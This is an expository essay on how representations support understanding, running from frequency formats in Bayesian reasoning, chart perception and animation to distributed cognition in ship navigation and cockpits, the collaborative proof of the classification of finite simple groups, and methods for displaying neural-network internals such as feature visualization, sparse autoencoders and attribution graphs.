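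The form of the question made a large difference. When asked directly for the chance of infection after a positive test, 8% of students answered correctly. When asked first for the chances of a positive test and then for how many of those chances went with infection, 43% did. With counts of people instead of chances, the figures were 18% and 58%, but the difference between chances and counts was not reliable.

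In *Base-rate respect* (2007), Barbey and Sloman took such results as evidence for the nested-sets hypothesis. They also cited an experiment in which 48% of 25 people solved a problem stated in percentages when it came with a drawing of nested circles. In a related experiment without the drawing, 20% did.

In a reply published with the article, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage pointed out that "3 chances out of 4" uses the same numbers as "3 people out of 4" and requires the same arithmetic. They said they had never claimed that counts of every kind would help. The reply fairly defends their account of the arithmetic, which predicted the result. It is a weaker defence of the evolutionary explanation, since people did about as well when the problem gave chances instead of counts of people.

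Showing how the groups nest is not enough on its own either. When Girotto and Gonzalez told participants that 84 of the 96 uninfected people did *not* test positive, the sets were just as well nested, but solvers had to subtract 84 from 96, and success fell from 53% to 35%. A good format therefore probably has to show how the groups fit together and also spare the reader some arithmetic. A leaflet designer can do both without settling the evolutionary question.

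### Training and harder problems

Training studies can help show whether counts help only because most people have little practice with percentages. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews several studies that trained people in both. In one, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem and others to draw trees or grids of counts. Accuracy started near zero and rose to about 60% with the formula and 75–90% with counts. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to about 20%, while the people taught with counts had kept their skill.

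When the researchers offered a reward, though, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them reviewed it. In a South Korean study, medical students reached about 86% with either method, and those who had already learned the formula often did at least as well with it as with counts. So practice can close much of the gap between the formula and counts, though people may need more practice to keep using the formula.

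Medical training by itself seems to help little. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, often confidently. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The sample was small, and the study did not test the problems with counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes an earlier study of 160 gynecologists, in which 21% solved a mammogram problem stated in probabilities. After learning to translate the probabilities into counts, 87% could solve it.

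Diagrams help with both formats. In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, visual aids were associated with success rates of 26% for percentages and 47% for counts. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which advanced medical students used diagrams that already contained all the relevant numbers. The students solved 70–73% of the problems stated in probabilities and 80% of those stated in counts, a much smaller gap than usual.

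Counts become awkward when there are many tests. A tree that covers every combination of results doubles in size with each new test, and for 20 tests it has over two million counts. Someone who can work with odds can avoid this if the tests' errors are independent. Each positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by the same number, here 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or about 8.3. A second positive result would raise the probability of cancer from about 8% to 41%, and a third would take only one more multiplication. The format that helps beginners most with one test may therefore not be the best for many tests.

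### What the eye judges accurately

Diagrams also depend on how well people can read quantities from them. The statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill tested this in *Graphical Perception* (1984). They asked people to look at two marked parts of a chart and estimate what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They measured the error as

log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

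The logarithm keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average, and the added 1/8 keeps the score defined for perfect answers, since zero has no logarithm. If the true value is 50%, an answer of 55% scores about 2.4 and an answer of 60% about 3.3. Doubling the error adds roughly 1 to the score.

Cleveland and McGill ranked the judgements from most to least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale, as with dots plotted against one axis.
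2. Position along identical scales that are not lined up, as in separate charts side by side.
3. Length, direction and angle.
4. Area.
5. Volume and curvature.
6. Shading and colour saturation.

Their 1984 experiments tested only part of this list. People's errors in judging length were about 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as their errors in judging position, and their errors in judging angle were almost twice as large. These results are the main experimental argument for replacing a pie chart, which people read partly by angle, with a bar chart whose bars start from the same line.

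Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the experiment in 2010 with paid online workers and added judgements of area. The results broadly matched the original ranking, even though the researchers could not control the workers' screens or surroundings. People judged areas less accurately than positions.

The ranking qualifies Larkin and Simon's assumption that looking takes almost no effort. It is less useful for predicting whether someone will understand a chart. A reader can misjudge a ratio by five percentage points and still see that sales are falling. Even someone who reads every bar exactly may have no idea why they are falling.

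### Graphs against tables

Researchers have often compared graphs with tables, with mixed results. *Cognitive Efficiency Considerations for Good Graphic Design* (Casner and Larkin, 1989) cites a review of 29 studies in which graphs were more useful for some tasks and less useful for others. Iris Vessey later explained such results by how well the format fits the task. Graphs suit questions about trends and comparisons, while tables suit looking up exact values, such as the 11:31 departure in Norman's flight timetable.

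Casner and Larkin's own experiment shows where the time goes. People had to find two connecting flights from Pittsburgh to Mexico City. Both flights had to have seats available, the wait between them could be no longer than four hours, and the total price could not exceed $500. Each of seven people solved ten problems with each of four displays:

| Display | Average time |
|---|---|
| Table of times, prices and availability | 19.3 seconds |
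| Boxes whose left and right ends show departure and arrival times | 10.1 seconds |
| The same boxes, with full flights shaded | 7.2 seconds |
| The same shaded boxes, with height showing the price | 7.4 seconds |

The boxes let people see the wait as a gap instead of subtracting one time from another, which saved about two seconds per comparison. People could also skip any flight that left too early. Shading let them skip full flights, which cut the number of search steps in a computer simulation to between about a half and three-quarters of what it had been. This is a constant-factor gain, since searching twice as many flights would still take about twice as much work.

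Showing prices as heights did not help, because adding the heights of two boxes in different places took about as long as adding two printed prices. This fits Cleveland and McGill's ranking, since the boxes did not share a baseline. The experiment was tiny, and Casner and Larkin designed the displays for this task, so the near-threefold saving is probably close to the best case. The boxes would also be poor for reading a ticket's exact price.

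Even for medical tests, whether probabilities or counts work better depends on the question. Fenwick and colleagues report that when people had to find the probability of having cancer *and* testing positive, they did better with probabilities than with counts in three of five displays. Those displays gave the probability directly, while people using counts had to find and combine two numbers.

### Animation and algorithm visualization

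In *Animation: Can It Facilitate?* (2002), Barbara Tversky, Julie Bauer Morrison and Mireille Bétrancourt examined whether animation helps explain things that move, and found the evidence unconvincing. In many of the studies that favoured animation, the animation showed steps that the still pictures left out, or allowed interaction that the pictures did not. These comparisons therefore didn't isolate the effect of movement.

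"Animation: can it facilitate?" proposed two conditions for a good animation. Its structure should match the structure of what it explains, and people should be able to perceive it accurately. The second condition is hard to meet. People had watched horses gallop for thousands of years, but painters often got the legs wrong until Eadweard Muybridge photographed the separate stages in the 1870s. A viewer of an animation also has to remember what has already passed, while a row of still pictures keeps every stage in view.

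Later evidence is more favorable to animation. Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner combined 26 studies in 2007 and found a modest but useful average advantage over still pictures of 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage was much larger when people were learning a physical procedure. An average across such varied studies can't show how much of the advantage came from movement and how much from extra information, so Tversky and her colleagues' objection still matters.

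Computer science teachers have used animation to show how algorithms work. To explain sorting, for example, a program might show bars of different heights swapping places until they are in order. Christopher Hundhausen, Sarah Douglas and John Stasko reviewed 24 experiments in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (2002). Just under half found a significant benefit from the visualization.

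How students used a visualization mattered more than what it showed them. Studies were more likely to find a difference when they varied the students' activity, such as having them predict the next step or choose the numbers to sort, than when they varied the pictures. A student who has to say which two bars will swap next can discover a misunderstanding that a passive viewer might miss. This fits van Nimwegen's finding that people learned less about a puzzle when the software gave them more help. Much of the benefit might therefore come from the exercises, which a teacher could set with pencil and paper.

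### Handling the material and answering questions

Physical interaction can help with medical-test problems too. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* reports five experiments in which people could move cards showing the problem's information. This improved their reasoning with both counts and probabilities. Making all the groups explicit on the cards did not explain the benefit, and neither did greater engagement with the task. These experiments are therefore better evidence that manipulation itself helps than the earlier experiment with numbered tokens.

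Interactive essays extend the idea to reading. An essay about taxes might let readers change a tax rate in the text and watch the result change. Controlled tests of whole essays are scarce, but researchers have tested some of their parts. Yea-Seul Kim, Katharina Reinecke and Jessica Hullman found in 2017 that people remembered and understood data better if they first predicted it or explained it to themselves. The gain again came from having people think about the answer, which a static page could also prompt them to do.

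*Quantum Country* (2019), an introduction to quantum computing by Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen, has questions throughout the text about what readers have just read. It repeats these questions over days, weeks and months, with longer gaps after correct answers. Matuschak and Nielsen call this format the mnemonic medium, and they hope that firmly remembering the basic definitions will make the later, harder material easier to follow.

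There is good evidence that such questions help people remember. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. A week later, those who had tried to recall it remembered 56% of the ideas, compared with 42% for those who had reread it.

But no independent controlled trial of the mnemonic medium itself seems to have been published. Records of how well *Quantum Country*'s readers answer its questions can't replace one, because the people who keep answering for months are probably unusually motivated. The records also mostly measure whether readers can repeat an answer they have already seen. To test understanding, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the essay with or without the questions, then ask both groups to work out what happens in a quantum circuit that the essay doesn't describe.

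## Observation of crews and research communities that share understanding

Nearly all the experiments so far tested people working alone on problems a researcher had chosen. On a ship or in a large research project, each person sees only part of the problem. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went to sea to study how individuals think in their everyday work. He realized only after his first study period aboard how much it mattered that the crew shared the thinking.

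### Following information around the bridge

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes how he talked his way aboard a US Navy ship in the 1980s while working for a Navy laboratory in San Diego. He recorded the crew on the navigation bridge and later transcribed the audio. For his work on airliners, he watched more than 100 flights from the cockpit.

Cognitive psychologists explain thinking by asking what form information takes and how it changes from one form to another. They have to infer this when the thinking happens inside a person's head, but on a ship's bridge they can observe much of it directly in dial readings, spoken numbers, log entries and pencil lines. Hutchins therefore treated the crew and its instruments as one system. He followed each piece of information from one form to the next and asked what the person at each step had to do.

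Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh set out the core idea of distributed cognition, which is that a cognitive process is defined by which parts work together, wherever those parts are. Zhang and Patel say thinking can be spread between heads and objects, across a group, and across space and time. With a chart, for example, thinking is spread across space and time, because the crew relies on measurements that surveyors made long before.

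### One position fix

Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarize the routine in their reviews of Hutchins's book:

1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look at landmarks through an alidade, a sight with a compass scale. Between them they read off the bearings of three landmarks, meaning their directions in degrees clockwise from north.
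2. They report the numbers by phone to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
4. The three lines cross at or near one point, which is where the ship is.

Without a chart, the plotter would need algebra. Suppose the ship is x miles east and y miles north of some starting point. A landmark at (a, b) with bearing θ gives the equation

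x − a = (y − b) tan θ

If a tower at (3, 4) bears 45° and a lighthouse at (3, 1) bears 135°, the equations are x − 3 = y − 4 and x − 3 = −(y − 1). Solving them puts the ship at (1.5, 2.5). On the chart, the plotter draws two lines and looks at where they cross.

| Aid | What the person does | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Alidade | Lines up a landmark and reads a number | Working out an angle from north |
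| Log | Writes down and reads back bearings | Remembering three numbers |
| Hoey | Draws a line at a set angle | Finding a tangent and writing an equation |
| Chart | Sees where the lines cross | Solving the equations |

Sailors use a third landmark to catch mistakes. Two lines will usually cross even if a sailor has misread a bearing, but a third line will then miss the crossing and leave a triangle. A one-degree error in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away shifts its line by about 65 metres.

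The sociologist Bruno Latour, another of the symposium's reviewers, thought Hutchins had not gone far enough. Hutchins sometimes writes as if sailors match the chart directly to the world, but Latour replied that engineers had put landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, by the entrance to San Diego harbour, because of the map. Much of the work that makes it easy to fix a ship's position therefore happens on land, years before the ship arrives.

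Hutchins's description of the procedure seems accurate. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, someone who had been on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987 recognized it, but noted that one of Hutchins's articles leaves out a second team that plots the position by radar at the same time. His book does mention that team. An observer has to decide where the system ends, and how capable a crew looks depends on whom the observer includes.

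### What happened when an instrument failed

Hutchins was aboard when a mechanical failure cost the ship its gyrocompass as it was entering harbour. A gyrocompass points to true north, so the sailors had been reading true bearings straight off the scale. With only a magnetic compass, someone has to add four numbers for each landmark:

true bearing = compass heading + correction for the ship's own magnetism + correction for local magnetic north + angle from the bow

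That makes nine additions for three landmarks. If the ship holds its heading, the crew can add the first three numbers once and reuse the total, which cuts the work to five additions.

The crew settled into a workable new routine. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) argues that the new division of labour emerged as people made small adjustments to whatever their neighbours were doing, and that nobody planned it, contrary to the common-sense view. This is only one incident, but few laboratories would have thought to stage it, and it shows how much arithmetic the crew had been spared while the gyrocompass worked.

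Training helps crews recover from such problems. A Navy report that Hutchins co-wrote explains that novices begin with the simplest jobs, such as gathering readings, then move up along the path the information takes. The person plotting the fix has therefore usually taken bearings too, and knows what mistakes to expect.

### Speed markers in a cockpit

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which give the wing more lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80.

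About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the plane's weight from a display, for example 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet to the card for 122,000. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15°, and a landing speed of 128 knots with full flaps. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to these four speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dials.

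After that, the pilots can look at whether the needle is close to a marker instead of remembering and comparing numbers. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot moves the lever. The markers also move the work to a quiet part of the flight, before the busy final approach.

Another marker, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target speed. Pilots also use it in a way its designers never planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so when the needle points to any part of the base, they can tell without subtracting that the speed is within five knots of the target.

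Hutchins concludes that the markers are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds" and do not improve either pilot's memory. This extends his view that a shopping list doesn't amplify memory. It is a convincing description of the task, because a pilot who could recall all four speeds perfectly would still have to read the scale and compare the reading with those speeds.

It is less clear how much the markers help. Hutchins compares the real cockpit with an imagined one that has no markers, but he did not watch crews land without them. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to take the markers away from some crews in a simulator. *Direct Interaction Representation of Cockpit Information Displays* (Zhang, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) predicted that instruments work better the more of the needed information they display, and ranked five navigation systems on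 that basis. But when Chuah, Zhang and Johnson later tested four sets of instruments, the differences between them seemed to fade with practice. Experienced pilots might therefore gain less from a good display than predicted.

Observation is also a poor way to count rare failures. Hutchins never saw a crew forget to set its landing speeds, but seeing no failures in 100 flights is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be alarmingly high for a mistake that can kill everyone aboard. His paper also describes a stylized procedure rather than recorded flights. A later article, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his account does not fully describe the cockpit system.

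### Does the crew understand where it is?

Hutchins claims that groups have cognitive abilities that nobody could predict from knowing the members. This can make a group worse as well as better. In his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication did not always help.

A ship's navigation team has a real but modest ability that no member has alone. In open water, one person usually does all the navigation, so a single sailor can perform every step. The team is faster, which matters when the ship is close to rocks, and has more chances to notice a mistake.

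A sceptic could accept all this and still object that it is only coordination. Ants also coordinate, and nobody concludes that an anthill understands its food supply. The four tests of understanding help to separate what the crew can do from what one member can do:

| Test | Crew with its instruments | Sailor taking bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Check the position | Yes, using the third line, the water depth and radar | Can repeat a reading, but can't tell whether the fix is right |
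| Use it | Yes, to steer the ship | No, because the chart is elsewhere |
| Predict from it | Yes, by extending the ship's track on the chart | Only roughly, by eye |
| Explain it | Only if some member can | Perhaps, but the job doesn't require it |

The crew passes the first three tests even though, as Keller and Bazerman emphasize, nobody is aware of everything going on. The sceptic's case is much stronger on the fourth, because only someone who understands the geometry can explain why the crossing lines show the ship's position. That explanation can't be found in the log or the hoey, and several people who each know a different step can't give it either.

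Passing the checking test also depends on people comparing independent sources. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite receiver lost its antenna signal. The receiver went on estimating the position from speed and heading, and the crew didn't notice for more than a day. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the accident, argues that automation creates new ways to go wrong and delays the discovery of errors. A crew watching one screen may have nothing to compare it with, so it can miss a bad reading that a crew drawing three lines every three minutes would see almost at once.

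### A theorem that took a hundred people

Navigation is routine, so it might be a poor guide to how people share understanding of something new. Latour expected this objection to Hutchins and answered that discoveries, too, belong to communities and their instruments. The classification of finite simple groups is probably the best test of this in mathematics.

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

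According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the theorem's original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Reading it at five pages every day would take more than eight years. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) call the proof possibly the first case of "big mathematics" and study the role of trust and consensus in it.

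Other mathematicians can use the classification of finite simple groups without reading its proof. To show that something holds for every finite simple group, they go through the list and check each family and each of the 26 sporadic groups. They can also predict that nobody will find a 27th. The community as a whole easily passes these tests of use and prediction, but it has had more trouble checking the proof.

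Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the argument for a class called quasithin groups existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, about 8% of the length of the whole proof. For two decades, mathematicians had used a theorem that nobody had fully proved.

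### A second proof before the experts retire

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun writing a second proof that would put most of the argument in one place. They hoped to fit it into about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared, and the work has continued for more than three decades since. Henke and Liebeck report in *Finite Groups, Fusion Systems and Applications* that a newer theory may help with a different programme to re-prove part of the theorem.

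The hurry comes from what the articles leave out. *AI写下近百万行代码* (Han Yangmei, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a project to check parts of the proof by computer, explains that the original articles use different notation and definitions, and often omit conditions that specialists were expected to know. Specialists also correct small misprints without noticing. Once they are gone, newcomers will find the same pages much harder to read. In terms of distributed cognition, libraries don't preserve the part of the proof that is in people's heads.

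A computer check in October 2026 showed how much this matters. Axiom, an AI company, used teams of AI agents to translate the original proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. The Chinese news site Huxiu traces the error to a 1986 argument by John Walter and reports that Axiom repaired it with help from Lyons and Solomon, using a theory Solomon developed in 1976 (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明*, 2026).

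The flaw had survived for 40 years in one of the most important proofs in mathematics, which is evidence that a hundred experts, each checking a part, can all miss the same mistake. Two veterans of the original project helped to fix it. This is good evidence that the community's understanding was real, since its members could still explain enough to mend the argument.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the computer-checked Lean version states the right theorem, and that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial for this. The author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A few people could read 5,600 lines, but not the 43.1 million lines in the full Lean proof.

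It is hard to say how much longer a proof a community could manage, because mathematicians have tried something on this scale only once or twice, and nobody can test how many group theorists were necessary. Sharing 15,000 pages among 100 people leaves each with 150, and the second proof would be about a third as long as the first, but both are constant-factor gains. A proof ten times as long as the first would need ten times as many specialists, or ten times as much reading from each, and everyone would have to trust more work that they had not read.

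## How displays of neural-network internals are made

Hutchins could follow a bearing from the alidade to the chart because each step produced something he could see or hear. Researchers can also record every step of a neural network's computation, but they get a huge collection of unlabeled numbers.

A neural network turns an input, such as a photo or a sentence, into an output through many simple calculations. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation for that input. Neurons at the same stage form a layer, and their activations feed into later layers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that people understand this arithmetic exactly but don't know why it leads to the behaviour they see.

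Researchers have to leave out most of a network's numbers to make a readable display. The display is therefore not informationally equivalent to the network, and a viewer needs to know what the researchers left out.

### Feature visualization

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a collection of photos for the ones that activate it most. But if the top photo shows a bird on a branch, it isn't clear whether the bird or the branch matters. Feature visualization gets around this by making an image from scratch. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the general formula:

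x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and x* is the image with the highest score. For example, the penalty might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that speckled images score worse than smooth ones.

A computer starts with random noise and works out which small change to each pixel would raise the score. It makes those changes and repeats the process:

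new x = x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The two εs set the size of the steps. This procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 rounds for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. They also shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly in each round, which suppresses noise.

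An image optimized without any penalty is usually a noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but that a person can't recognize. With a penalty, the viewer may see recognizable parts, such as pieces of shiny green pepper scattered over the image. But a penalty on differences between pixels also removes some real edges. The most realistic pictures come from adding a second network that has learned what photos look like, but then the viewer can't tell which details came from the network under study.

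A single picture can also mislead because a neuron may respond to several things. For one neuron, Olah and colleagues made an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photos that activated it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

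### Activation atlases

Pictures of single neurons don't show which neurons are active together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of common combinations in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photos into categories:

1. They ran a million photos through the network and picked one random patch of each. For each patch, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in one layer, which might be a list of 512 numbers.
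2. A program called UMAP placed each list as a dot on a flat map, trying to keep similar lists close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each square.
4. They made a feature visualization for each average and labelled it with the category it most supported.

The display is a large map of small pictures. In one layer, animal heads fill the top left corner. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which blends into beaches and open water.

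Each step loses information. The map shows only what appeared in the million photos. No flat map can preserve all the distances between lists of 512 numbers, so a smooth path from sand to water on the map might not be smooth in the network. Averaging can hide rare patterns. If a square contains 99 patches of fur and one wheel, the viewer will see fur. The maps of two layers also don't line up, so a viewer can't follow a pattern from one layer to the next.

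Both displays date from 2017 to 2019, when much of this research was on image networks. The displays don't transfer easily to language models, partly because words can't change in tiny steps as pixels can. Researchers now mostly show real passages of text instead.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature pages

Many researchers took the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars as a sign that neurons were the wrong thing to display. Their leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern is called a feature when it responds to a recognizable property of the input.

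A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find features. In a standard version, the encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths f, which is usually much longer, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The Ws and bs are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

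L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part measures the error in the decoder's copy. The second part penalizes every active feature, so the network learns to describe each input with only a few features. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate copies. Designers also have to limit the size of the decoder's weights; otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making all the feature strengths tiny.

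Suppose that a network had only two activations, which can be negative, and used them for three concepts:

| Concept | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Rugby | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rice | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Someone who saw only that the first activation was −0.5 couldn't tell rugby from rice. An encoder can separate them by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in each row and adding the products. For a text about rain, this gives 1 for rain and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and the decoder then rebuilds the activations exactly.

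If a text is about both rain and rugby, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The encoder gives 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for rugby and 0 for rice. These are the right concepts, but at half strength, so the rebuilt activations are also half as large as they should be. The method works best when few concepts are present at once.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. But features come out of training as numbered rows without names. To find out what one means, a researcher opens its page, which typically has three parts:

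- Top examples are the passages that activate the feature most, with colour showing its strength on each word.
- An activation histogram shows how often each strength occurs.
- A label, usually written by another language model, summarizes the examples in a few words.

The top examples can make a feature look tidier than it is, because they leave out weak activations. The same kind of page can describe a neuron. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes one that is most active on text about the Titanic but also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. A viewer who saw only the top examples would probably call it a Titanic neuron. The histogram shows how common the weaker activations are, but someone still has to read the passages that cause them.

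### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features work together to produce an answer, which a feature page doesn't. It is a diagram of which features contributed to one output and through which other features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses one to investigate how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state and then identify its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

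#### Building a replacement model

A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. The researchers first train a transcoder to stand in for the neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads.

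In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} converts them into contributions to layer ℓ. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Swapping a model's neurons for features gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a smaller model with 18 layers. On prompts where the original was right but not very confident, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's about half the time.

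To study a single prompt, researchers correct the copy by adding an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real output and by reusing the original model's attention patterns. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for that prompt.

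#### Drawing and pruning the graph

The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another:

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

The value of an edge is the strength of its source multiplied by the weight of the source's connection to the target. For example, if a Texas feature has strength 4 and its connection to a feature for outputting "Austin" has weight 0.5, the edge's value is 2. The edges into a feature add up to the total that determines its strength, because the researchers have fixed everything else that could complicate the sum, including the attention patterns.

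The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With Anthropic's usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces by 20% the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may still be left, far too many to take in at once.

People do the last step by hand. They read the feature pages, decide which features have similar meanings and roles, and put these into one box. For the Dallas prompt, the main route looks roughly like this:

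```
Dallas ───→ Texas ──────────┐
                            ├──→ say Austin ──→ "Austin"
capital ──→ say a capital ──┘
```

"Say Austin" is the researchers' name for features that make "Austin" a more likely next word. The diagram shows the two-step route through Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues found that shortcuts from memory also contributed to the answer.

The researchers then tested the route by changing activations in the original model. Turning down the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence for the route than the diagram alone, particularly because the researchers had chosen the groups before seeing the effects.

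#### What the graph leaves out

Feynman's diagrams translate into mathematics line by line. The edges of an attribution graph are also exact numbers, but a box labelled "Texas" cannot be translated back exactly, because it depends on which features someone chose to put in it. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams highly distilled and subjective simplifications.

The error terms mark what the transcoder missed. Nobody can interpret them, but the viewer can see how much of the answer passes through them.

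Because the graph reuses the attention patterns, it shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the name of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by a bracket and the letter N. The model correctly completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had hardly any influence, probably because it mainly affected where attention went. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

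Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The Dallas diagram is therefore one of the better results. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so someone who wants to know how the model handles capitals in general has to make and compare many.

### Should the display show neurons or features?

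Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are worth using only if neurons are hard to read directly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which people often confuse. Polysemanticity is the observation that many neurons each respond to unrelated things. Superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata says the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share.

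Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. After later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, these neurons should have mixed unrelated concepts instead.

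For language models, the main evidence on how many jobs a neuron has is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimates that about 90% of the halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many that appear to mix several jobs seem to have started with one idea. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

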